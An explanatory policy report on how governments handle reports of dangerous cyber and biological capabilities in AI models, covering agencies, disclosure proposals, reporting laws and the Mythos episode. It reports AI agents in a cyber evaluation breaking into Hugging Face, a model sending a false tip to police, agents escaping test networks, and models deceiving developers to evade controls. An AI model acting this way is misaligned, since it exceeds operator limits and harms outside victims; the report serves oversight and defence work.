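# How governments can respond to reports of dangerous cyber or biological capabilities in AI models

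## Dual-use capabilities and the agencies that deal with them

A dual-use capability is an ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) model that people can use for both legitimate work and serious attacks. Governments worry most about large general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers rarely intend to make these models dangerous, but the ability to help with attacks comes with general skill at programming or science.

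Finding flaws in software is the clearest cyber example of a dual-use capability. A model that can find an error in a program's source code that lets an outsider take control is useful to the company that maintains the program, which can repair the error, but it is just as useful to a criminal who finds the error first. In biology, a model that can explain why a virus will not grow in a laboratory culture saves a vaccine researcher time, but it could also help someone who intends harm solve the same problem.

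A capability report is any claim made to a government, whether by the developer, an outside tester or another agency, that a particular model has a dangerous dual-use capability. Most of the leading developers are American, so much of the work of dealing with these reports falls to US officials, who do most of it with the developers' consent. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes current US policy on advanced models as an expansion of voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing. As a result, the officials who know most about a model often have no power to order any action on it.

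### Capability, safeguards and incidents

Developers use refusals, filters, monitoring and access rules to limit what users can do with a model's capabilities. A model may be able to write a working attack but refuse when a user asks for one. Officials therefore need to know what the model can do without these safeguards and, separately, how much effort a determined user would need to get past them.

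Developers frequently give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) models with reduced or removed safeguards to test, according to the announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI is the model-testing unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. If it tested only the public version of a model, a low score could mean either that the model lacked the capability or that a filter blocked its use.

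The remedy depends on whether a report reveals only a weak filter or a dangerous capability in the model itself. If someone has tricked a chatbot into reciting textbook material, the developer can tighten the filter, and that may be enough. A dangerous capability remains in the model even with a tighter filter, and someone can still use it by finding another way around the filter or by stealing the model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work.

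Safeguards are least effective on open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights. Anyone can run or alter such a model, including by training it to stop refusing harmful requests, and nobody can recall it. Officials assessing an open-weight model have to assume that attackers will use its full capability.

A capability is also different from an incident, which has already happened. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects US civilian federal networks, published voluntary guidance on a new kind of incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" (SI, for "super intelligence", is now the federal term for AI) as an event in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator imposed.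 Frances Green, a lawyer, explains in the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* that a computer system or its information is the target in a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident.

If a criminal instructs a model to break into a hospital's network, that is a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident, because the model followed its instructions. If a developer finds in a closed test that its unreleased model can build working attacks, it has a capability to report but no incident of either kind. The three agencies tell organisations to meet any legal duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA and law enforcement first, and then to send details of control incidents voluntarily to CAISI and NSA.

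NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the slides of a workshop in May, makes a similar distinction. It defines information sharing as a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, and incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated authority. A warning about what a model could do, if not prompted by an incident, is closer to information sharing, so officials who wait for an incident report may hear nothing until someone has used the capability.

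### Evaluation, uplift and thresholds

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. The cheapest kind is the automated benchmark, a fixed set of tasks whose answers software can check. Other evaluations have experts work with the model, or give it practice networks to attack. A score depends on the version of the model, the tools and time it had, the number of attempts, and whether the safeguards were on, so two careful teams can report quite different figures for the same model. NIST sought comments until 31 March 2026 on draft guidance for benchmark tests of language models. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledged that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge.

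A benchmark measures the model by itself. Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance with the model over the same person's performance with other available tools. As a formula, let *p*₁ be the share of people who complete a task with the model and *p*₀ the share who complete it with search engines, textbooks and older software:

uplift = *p*₁ − *p*₀

If 30 people in 100 succeed at a task with the model and 20 in 100 succeed without it, the uplift is ten percentage points. Experimenters usually compare two randomly assigned groups, because people who have already tried a task are no longer new to it. A model can score very well on a written biology test and still give little uplift if a search engine would have helped those people nearly as much. Small differences can also mislead, since a rise from 1 success in 100 to 3 in 100 is only two points but triples the number of people who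 succeed.

An uplift figure depends heavily on what the comparison group may use. If its members have last year's models, each new model may show only a small gain over the one before, even though the total gain over having no such models keeps growing. Officials reading an uplift figure should therefore ask first for the baseline. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the agency's public guidance on evaluating uplift is still a draft, which opened for comment on 24 November with a deadline of 22 February.

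A capability threshold is a level of ability, set by a developer or a government, that triggers added precautions. Several developers publish their own. The US government has a classified threshold for cyber capability under Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, which covers testing and early access. A model becomes a "covered frontier model" if the Director of NSA determines that it has passed this threshold. Thresholds make decisions easier by reducing a range of ability to a yes or a no, but they are somewhat artificial, since a model just below the line is about as dangerous as one just above it.

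Even if a model's capability has been measured accurately, an attacker still needs a motive, time, money and, in biology, materials and practical skill to cause harm, and has to get past any defences the target has. Tests on practice networks without human defenders overstate how dangerous a model would be in a real attack, while poor tools or an impatient tester can lead to underestimates of what a patient attacker could do with it.

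In December 2026, NSA responded to AI developers' announcements of discoveries that bear on encryption, the mathematics that keeps data secret. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that NSA called the discoveries, alongside possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" and gave the agencies that work with national security systems a list of upgrades. In a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, NSA also said that progress in AI so far posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to encryption. The two messages are compatible because a threat can be serious before it is immediate. An attack that Anthropic found, for instance, would need a quantum computer, and quantum computing is still in development. But replacing encryption is slow and costly, and foreign intelligence services already collect data that they hope to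 read later, so agencies that wait until the threat is immediate will start too late.

### The six steps of a response

A government's response to a capability report has six steps.

1. Receive. An agency takes in the claim and passes it to people who can assess it. This fails when the report lands on a desk where nobody recognises what it is.
2. Judge. Officials estimate how credible the claim is and how fast they must move, usually before any independent test. They can dismiss a real danger, or mobilise for a marketing claim.
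3. Get access. Testers obtain the model, ideally in a version with fewer safeguards. In the United States this normally takes the developer's agreement, which the developer can delay or withhold.
4. Test. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations and NSA leads the classified cyber benchmarking. The wrong tasks, or too little time, will produce a confident answer to a question nobody asked.
5. Decide. Officials weigh the results against the model's value to defenders, scientists and the economy. A decision can stall when several agencies have a say and none has the last word.
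6. Act. The government chooses measures, from warnings and software repairs to limits on who may use the model. Measures fail when they come after release, or when the agency that chose them has no power over the company concerned.

The order of these steps can vary. If attackers may already be exploiting a flaw that a model found, CISA has good reason to warn network operators before anyone has tested the model. If a test is poor, officials may go back to the developer to ask for better access.

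### Who does what

CAISI is the natural first contact for a developer. NIST's official page for the unit, now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* after its new name, describes it as industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing commercial systems. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, evaluates American and foreign models, and checks the foreign ones for backdoors. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's announcement of agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

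The table lists the main US bodies. The column on what each body can order matters most in an emergency, because it shows which of them can compel people to act rather than having to persuade them.

| Body | Expertise | What it can order | What it can only advise or request |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Nothing | Access to models; changes by developers |
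| NSA | Code-breaking, foreign intelligence, protection of classified networks | Security measures on national security systems; it also determines which models are covered frontier models | Precautions by developers and private network operators |
| CISA | Software flaws and defence of civilian federal networks | Repairs by civilian federal agencies, through binding operational directives | Repairs by states, local authorities and infrastructure operators |
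| National Cyber Director | Cyber strategy and coordination at the White House | Nothing directly | Policy and spending across agencies; advice to the President |
| Treasury | Security of the financial sector; lead on a clearinghouse for AI-related software flaws | Sanctions on foreign people and companies | Information-sharing by developers |
| Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security | Export controls on dual-use goods and technology | Licences for exports | Restraint in purely domestic use |
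| Energy Department and its laboratories | Nuclear weapons science, biology, supercomputing, classified test sites | Work at its own laboratories; protection of nuclear-weapon secrets | Test design; precautions by developers |
| Homeland Security | Biological, chemical and infrastructure threats; CISA belongs to it | Security measures by some transport and pipeline operators, besides CISA's directives | Precautions by developers and most other infrastructure owners |
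| Health and Human Services | Disease, pathogens, vaccines and treatments | Controls at laboratories that hold listed dangerous pathogens; conditions on research it funds | Precautions by developers; screening of orders by gene-synthesis companies |

Most of these powers cover the government's own networks and laboratories. The Bureau of Industry and Security comes closest to having ordinary authority over a developer's product, but that authority depends on an export. The government has not relied only on developers' consent, though. The Congressional Research Service also reports that the Administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggests that Congress consider how such a step affects companies' willingness to cooperate.

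The government has less official structure for dealing with biological capabilities than with cyber capabilities. CAISI has a written mandate to cover both, since NIST lists biosecurity and chemical weapons, along with cybersecurity, among the demonstrable risks the unit will focus on. The same page names the Energy Department and Homeland Security among CAISI's evaluation partners. It does not name Health and Human Services, but the list is open-ended and nothing prevents CAISI from calling on that department. The June order adds little for biology, since its benchmark measures cyber capability and it assigns no tasks to Health and Human Services. A report of biological capability can therefore reach competent testers at CAISI, but there is no counterpart to the NSA determination for biology.

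Three bodies matter most on the European side:

- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's model-testing body, tests models with developers' agreement and cannot order changes.
- Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, advises government, companies and the public on cyber threats and has no general power to compel them.
- The EU AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission, to which it belongs, can demand information and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

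### The change to "super intelligence"

Several of the American names changed in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. It doesn't require them to change earlier regulations, presidential actions or contracts.

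Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but an "SI system" in a federal document may be quite modest. Under Marine Corps guidance that implements the order, SI covers the same technologies as the statutory definition of AI, and the rules on security and acquisition are unchanged, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*.

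The unit began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department renamed it CAISI in 2025, and it later became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It did nearly all its published testing in 2026 as CAISI, so that name is clearer for the whole period. Its role as industry's main contact for testing is described in almost the same words before and after the change to CAISSI.

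General Paul Nakasone, then NSA's outgoing director, announced the agency's AI Security Center in September 2023 as part of its existing Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, according to AP's *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023). It is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, the name used in NSA's October press release on the incident guidance (NSA, 2026). The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office in November. The Super Intelligence Force, by contrast, is a new coordinating group under the Director of National Intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

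Anyone tracing a case across the autumn needs to search under both sets of names. The NSA staff working under those names may also be moving. An unnamed source told Nextgov/FCW that a wider reorganisation, with a new mission centre for AI, would begin in October 2026 and be fully operational in January 2027, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*.

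## How a report reaches the government

A report that a model is dangerous can come from the company that built it, a government tester, an outside researcher, a rival company, an intelligence service or the victim of an attack. Each has different evidence, and most have something to gain from making the model look more or less dangerous than it is. Officials therefore need to know where a report came from before they decide how much to rely on it.

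### What each sender knows and wants

A developer can usually report first, because it has the model before anyone else. It can send officials the results of its own evaluations, often run on versions of the model with few safeguards, and offer them the model itself. But the developer decides which tests to run and which of the results officials see.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical cyber level, the highest of the company's own capability thresholds, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level, and two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers. The August wording meant only that tests had not shown the capability to be absent. Even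 so, an agency that started work in August had nearly four weeks before the release began, while one that waited for the firm declaration had two days.

A developer can gain from overstating a capability, because customers and investors may take a warning about a model's power as a sign of its quality. It can also gain from understating one, because a serious report may delay a release or lead to restrictions. Cautious wording like OpenAI's in August is fairly safe for a company, since later tests can hardly prove it wrong. Officials can learn more from what the company does. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter controls, and unlike a statement, a pause slows the developer's work.

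Companies also have reasons to stay silent that have little to do with the model. For *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 experts from government, industry and research organisations about how such reports are shared. They found that developers worried about leaks from agencies with poor security, which could expose trade secrets or damage the developers' reputation.

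Officials can compare results more easily when the government runs the tests, since the same team can run the same tasks on several models. How early they get the results depends on when the developer hands over the model. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced American models at the start of August. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of the process remained confidential. Secrecy keeps attackers from learning what testers found, but an official in another department may then receive a conclusion without the method behind it.

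Testing agencies have their own interests. An alarming result can help an agency justify its budget. An agency that needs developers' consent to test their next models, as CAISI and UK AISI do, has a reason to word an unwelcome result gently.

Outside researchers mostly work on models that are already public, so their reports tend to come late. They send transcripts or a demonstration, which can show that an ordinary customer can get past the safeguards. An outside report about Anthropic's model Fable 5 reached the US government in 2026. A striking finding can build a researcher's reputation, and a researcher who cannot see the model's internal test results may mistake textbook material for something new. O'Brien and colleagues expected independent reporters to send more reports of lower credibility, a few of which would still be important.

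Some outsiders have good legal reasons not to report what they find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a tester who gets a model to produce nuclear-weapon secrets might break the Atomic Energy Act or the Espionage Act by receiving them. Someone who makes a controlled substance to check that a model's recipe works might also commit a crime. Testers under contract have often signed non-disclosure agreements. If a tester and a developer disagree about how serious a finding is, there is no obvious body to settle it. Some researchers who cannot find a trusted channel publish their findings instead, so attackers learn of the capability at the same time as the government.

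A rival company can judge a model better than most outsiders because it can run the same tests on its own systems. But it gains directly if the government delays a competitor, so officials should ask for evidence that others can reproduce. A rival may also stay silent if its own model has the same capability. Developers rarely share evaluation results with each other, partly because they are unsure whether antitrust law allows it.

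An incident provides evidence from real conditions, but only after a model has used the capability. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

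People affected by other incidents waited much longer to hear about them. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach, and Google took about four months to confirm another, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but the delays he lists are specific enough for others to check.

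Victims sometimes exaggerate an attacker's skill to excuse weak defences, or say as little as possible for fear of lawsuits. Developers are more likely to stress errors in the set-up. According to TechRadar, for instance, Anthropic blamed its own incidents mainly on operational failures and faults in the software around its models. Such an explanation may be true but not account for the model's capability. A mistake in a test network can let an agent reach the internet, but the agent still needs skill to break into a well-defended company.

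Intelligence services may learn of models that no developer will report, such as those built in secret by a foreign government or adapted by criminals from public weights. The services work from intercepted messages, human sources and traces left by attacks. This evidence is often fragmentary, and its timing is unpredictable. Services have some reason to overstate the danger, since politicians blame them more for a missed warning than for a false alarm. They also hold back details that could expose a source, and the officials who receive the report may be unable to ask the developer about it.

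### The coordinated disclosure proposal

In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues found no US office that acted as a clearinghouse for capability reports. Their proposal, Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities, would create one. They borrowed the idea from software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and the two publish the details once users can protect themselves. The aim in both cases is to give defenders as much time as possible before attackers find out.

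The process has five steps:

1. Finders identify the capability. They may be the developer's own staff, contracted testers, independent researchers or government evaluators. A finder outside the company tells both the developer and the coordinator.
2. The coordinator, ideally a government office, takes in the report on a standard form. It collects only what it needs to pass the report on, because a file of dangerous capabilities would be a target for spies. Known experts could use an electronic signature that puts their reports near the top of the pile.
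3. The coordinator's staff triage the report, which means checking what kind of capability it concerns and how urgent it is. The proposed model is a system that CISA uses for software flaws, which leads to decisions such as "Track", "Attend" and "Act" instead of a score from one to ten.
4. The coordinator distributes the report to all the agencies and companies in the relevant working group at once. If no agency clearly owns the problem, the coordinator keeps responsibility until it finds one.
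5. The working group checks the finding and organises the response. A lead agency with knowledge of the field runs each group. Where hundreds or thousands of people might die, the President and the National Security Council take over.

Triage is hard partly because officials may interpret the same severity label differently. O'Brien and colleagues note that one official might call a capability "high" if it could cause ten deaths, while another might reserve the word for a thousand. They want developers and agencies to agree on rough orders of magnitude in advance. Several of their experts also worried that a system built to catch sudden jumps would miss a danger that grew in small steps, none alarming enough to report.

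In the paper's invented cyber example, a developer discovers during training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The coordinator passes the report to CISA, which confirms the finding and alerts the National Security Council. Agencies then use the model to find flaws for operators to repair. A hostile state builds a similar model a year later, but its attacks have little effect. Early notice is valuable in this example because operators repair their systems within that year, which many real operators would struggle to do.

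*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) estimates that such a system would cost $8 million in its first year. That would pay for 15 staff to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, or roughly 7 to 67 each. Staff would have time to investigate properly at the lower end of that range, but at the upper end each person would have to deal with more than one report a week, including some that need an expert in biology and others an expert in computer security.

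They would put the office in the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. In 2024 the bureau already received reports from developers under an executive order, and its work on export controls had given it knowledge of AI and AI chips. They also considered CAISI's predecessor at NIST, because NIST is not a regulator and companies might speak more freely to it. In the longer paper, O'Brien and colleagues are less certain about the bureau and do not describe any agency as the obvious home. They list CISA, which has experience sharing threat information with companies, and an Energy Department office with access to classified test sites.

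The case for the bureau has weakened since then, because the executive order under which it received those reports is no longer in force. CAISI has a stronger claim now that it is industry's main contact for testing. But its dealings with developers depend on agreements, as would the fallback that Kraprayoon and colleagues suggested in case the order ended. They proposed contracts under which companies would share information and the government would promise to keep it confidential and not use it in antitrust cases. Such contracts might encourage willing companies to report more, but they could not make an unwilling company report.

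Unlike a software flaw, a dangerous capability in an AI model often can't be patched. A software flaw belongs to a particular product, and once users have installed the maker's repair, publishing the details does little harm. An AI developer can limit access to a model or train it to refuse dangerous requests, but may be unable to remove the capability without also removing useful skill in programming or biology. Other developers may build models with the same capability within months, so secrecy does little more than give people time to respond.

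The repairs therefore have to happen outside the model. In the paper's biological example, academic researchers find that a design tool can produce plausible new viruses. The response includes better screening of DNA orders, work on vaccines, and limits on who may use the tool. The paper assumes that others could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months. Dozens of organisations would have to act, most of which had no part in creating the problem. Replacing vulnerable encryption raises the same difficulty, as the disclosures of December 2026 showed.

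A researcher who finds a software flaw can press a slow company to fix it by setting a date for publishing the details, commonly 90 days away. This threat makes less sense for a dangerous capability in an AI model, since the developer may have nothing to fix and publication would mostly help attackers. Outside researchers therefore have less leverage over AI developers than over software companies, so a government office that could demand an answer from the developer would be more useful to them.

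Parts of the proposal now exist in some form. The Treasury-led clearinghouse handles software flaws that AI models find, so it is closer to ordinary vulnerability disclosure. It can help get a flaw repaired, but a report about the model that found the flaw still needs to go to CAISI or NSA.

### Legal duties to report

Several laws require developers to tell a government something, but most concern incidents. The table compares the main duties.

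| Duty | What triggers a report | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Does it cover a capability found in a test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, repealed 2025) | Training a very large model; results of its safety tests | Commerce Department | Continuing; Commerce proposed quarterly reports | $10,000 fine or a year in prison for wilful failure, under the Defense Production Act | Yes |
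| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident; assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days for incidents; every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, for risk summaries | $1 million per violation | Partly, through the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A safety incident | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Mostly no |
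| EU AI Act | A model meets the test for "high-impact capabilities"; a serious incident | European Commission, including its AI Office | Two weeks for the model; "without undue delay" for incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Partly |

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, came closest to a duty to report capabilities. It applied to "dual-use foundation models" and named three kinds of danger: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyber attacks; and evading human control. Developers had to send the government the results of tests for such abilities even if nothing had gone wrong.

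The order's legal basis was weak. It relied on a section of the Defense Production Act that earlier administrations had used only for limited surveys of the defence industry, and O'Brien and colleagues warned that a permanent and complicated reporting system might not survive a challenge. They also doubted that the Bureau of Industry and Security could share the information widely enough. President Trump repealed the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on its legality.

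California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over the model counts only if it causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk" counts only once it has happened. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts even if no one is harmed, but only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

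Under SB 53, finding a dangerous capability in a closed test does not count as a critical safety incident. The finding may still reach the state, because large developers must send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but a quarterly summary could arrive months after the test. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help to a person making a biological weapon, but for cyber it covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so a model that greatly helps a human hacker might fall outside it.

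California's SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger. O'Brien and colleagues had found this kind of legal protection missing in 2024. The law also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows much of California's law. Its 72-hour reporting deadline is shorter than California's usual 15 days, so the state should hear of incidents sooner, but an incident must still occur before the deadline starts to run. Officials should check whether Illinois's SB 315 also requires an incident, since a law about "frontier AI safety" may not cover a capability that nobody has used.

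The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the American order. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will. The notification alerts the AI Office to a powerful model, but the developer need not disclose in it whether the model can write cyberattacks or help someone develop a biological virus. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to send the AI Office a more detailed report on each such model's risks around the time of its release. Britain has no comparable statutory duty, and UK AISI learns about capabilities through its agreements with developers and its own tests.

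Astra shows how much it matters what triggers a report. Under the Biden order, OpenAI would have had to give the Commerce Department its results from testing Astra's cyber capability. Under SB 53 alone, OpenAI could have held the same results until its next summary to California, and the federal government would have had no right to them. OpenAI chose to speak publicly in August, but another company with the same results could lawfully have said much less.

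The federal government has not chosen a replacement. The administration is considering a federal reporting requirement, and Congress is weighing a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

### The October 2026 practices

The voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 are broader than the state laws because they also include reporting near-misses. A near-miss is an event that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. It may be the first sign of a new capability, for example if an agent finds a way out of its test network but monitoring software stops it in time.

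The agencies want developers to be ready both to receive reports and to send them. Before any incident, a developer should decide how it will score severity and set up a way for outsiders to report trouble caused by its agents. After an incident, it should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, even if the agent used those systems only to reach another target. According to National Law Review, the practices also include sharing timelines and transcripts with the victims' response teams and passing lessons to the other companies involved, such as those that supplied the model or ran the evaluation.

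CAISI and NSA ask that voluntary reports include what the agent did without permission and why, not just that it broke into a system. Officials need these details to judge the model's capability. Someone who reads only that a server was compromised can't tell whether the model used a stolen password or discovered a flaw by itself, but a transcript can show this. The practices also recommend telling the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

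The practices set no fixed deadline for the voluntary reports and carry no penalty. Legal duties to report to CISA come first, but they are still limited. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), federal civilian agencies must report cyber incidents, while CISA only encourages most other organisations to do so. Once CISA's rule takes effect, a 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The rule was still under White House review on 11 November, and it was not publicly known whether its final terms would cover AI developers.

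A control incident must be something a model did without instruction, so the practices don't cover models used by criminals or agents directed by an attacker through hidden text on a web page. In either case, the victim may file an ordinary cyber report that doesn't mention the model, leaving CAISI and NSA with nothing to assess.

The Mitiga executive objects mainly, in TechRadar, that the agencies wrote for organisations that train or test agents, while the victims his article lists were doing neither when the agents reached them. The notification practices help victims only after a developer has noticed what its agent did. He says a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. Victims who keep their own good records may be able to report an incident sooner.

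NIST is working on broader guidance. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency may divide its main incident-response publication into one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The second part could cover criminals who use a model to attack others. NIST also plans to examine what technical evidence AI reports should contain.

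## Judging how credible and urgent a report is

Officials usually have to decide how fast to act before they can test a claim themselves. They need to judge how likely the claim is to be true and, separately, how soon someone could get hurt if it is. A vague claim about a model that anyone can download may deserve a check the same day, while a well-documented claim about a model kept inside a company can often wait a few days. The coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues proposed would make these judgments, but without one they fall to whichever agency receives the report.

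In August 2026, five Democratic senators wrote to ask the Trump administration what criteria officials would use to distinguish three kinds of problem that call for different responses: isolated jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards), flaws that a developer can fix, and capabilities that create unacceptable risk (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

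### Questions to ask before any new test

An official can answer most of these questions from the sender's records and a few phone calls.

1. What exactly did the model do? Finding a flaw, writing code that exploits it and using that code to take over a computer are increasingly difficult, but people say "hacked" for all of them. If the model only found flaws, the owners of the software have a repair list and probably some time. If it completed the attack, officials should assume that others could soon do the same.
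2. What was the target? Success against an old flaw with a published repair proves little, because the model may have read about it in training. Success on an undefended practice network also counts for less. Success against up-to-date software that hospitals or banks use is much more urgent, and it also tells officials whom to warn.
3. How much did people help? If an expert picked the target, supplied a password and corrected the model's mistakes, the capability mostly helps attackers who have experts of their own, such as foreign intelligence services. If the model worked alone from a one-line instruction, unskilled criminals could use it too.
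4. How many attempts did it take? Senders tend to show the attempt that worked, so officials should ask for the failures. One success in 200 attempts is worrying if attackers can practise on their own copy of the software. It is less worrying if the first failure would set off an alarm.
5. Were the safeguards on? If they were, any customer may be able to do the same today, and the developer needs to know within hours. If they were off, the danger depends on how well the safeguards hold and how well the developer protects the weights.
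6. Could existing tools do the same? Testers can sometimes find out in an afternoon by giving the same task to an older public model. If the older model succeeds, attackers have already had the capability for some time, and restricting the new model will achieve little unless it is much faster or cheaper.
7. Who already has access? The answer should include staff, contractors, customers and trusted partners, the organisations that get a powerful model before general release, chiefly to strengthen defences. A short list makes a report less urgent, but the list may be incomplete. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, notes in International Business Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* that hackers already buy American identities to reach restricted models.
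8. Can the developer withdraw access? If the model runs only on servers that the developer controls, it can cut users off within hours, so officials can afford to investigate for a little longer. The developer of an open-weight model has no such option, so work on defences has to start while the claim is still uncertain.
9. How soon could an attacker use it? Officials should look for a planned release date, signs of theft and rival models that are close behind. This answer sets the deadline for everything else.

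The deadline comes from counting backwards:

latest start = days until attackers have the capability − days to test − days to repair

If the developer plans to release the model in 30 days, testing takes 14 days and repairs take 21, testing needed to start five days ago. Officials then have to ask for repairs before testing is finished, or ask the developer to delay the release.

### Senator Warner's statement about Mythos

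On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that an AI model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in only hours. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. The model was Mythos, which Anthropic had released only to vetted organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Taken literally, Warner's words described an emergency for every agency that handles secrets.

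The setting of the remark gives some reason for caution. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), the hearing was an open session with four witnesses, from an industry association and three research organisations. None of them represented the NSA. Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* placed the remark in an Intelligence Committee hearing instead, which makes it sound more like official testimony.

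Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of advanced models before release. Virtual Uncle's blog post *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America* gives a longer version of the remark, in which he says "thank God it was Anthropic" and warns against relying on voluntary tests by a less ethical company. The blog is a weak source for exact words. The committee's hearing page has no transcript, and the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026) has extracts only from Senator Elizabeth Warren's part, so an official who needs the full wording should check the video.

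The quotation spread after The Economist printed it. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, social media users turned it into "NSA confirms a breach". Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, replied that reading the quotation literally would be a mistake and that he should have added caveats. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions.

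An anonymous US official gave a much milder account on 23 June, in an Associated Press report that NDTV carried as *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run tests together under Project Glasswing, the company's programme for securing critical software. Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean that it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

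A commenter on the online forum Hacker News quotes what they describe as an update from The Economist, in which a US official says Warner misunderstood the NSA director. The comment is poor evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the official's account to AP.

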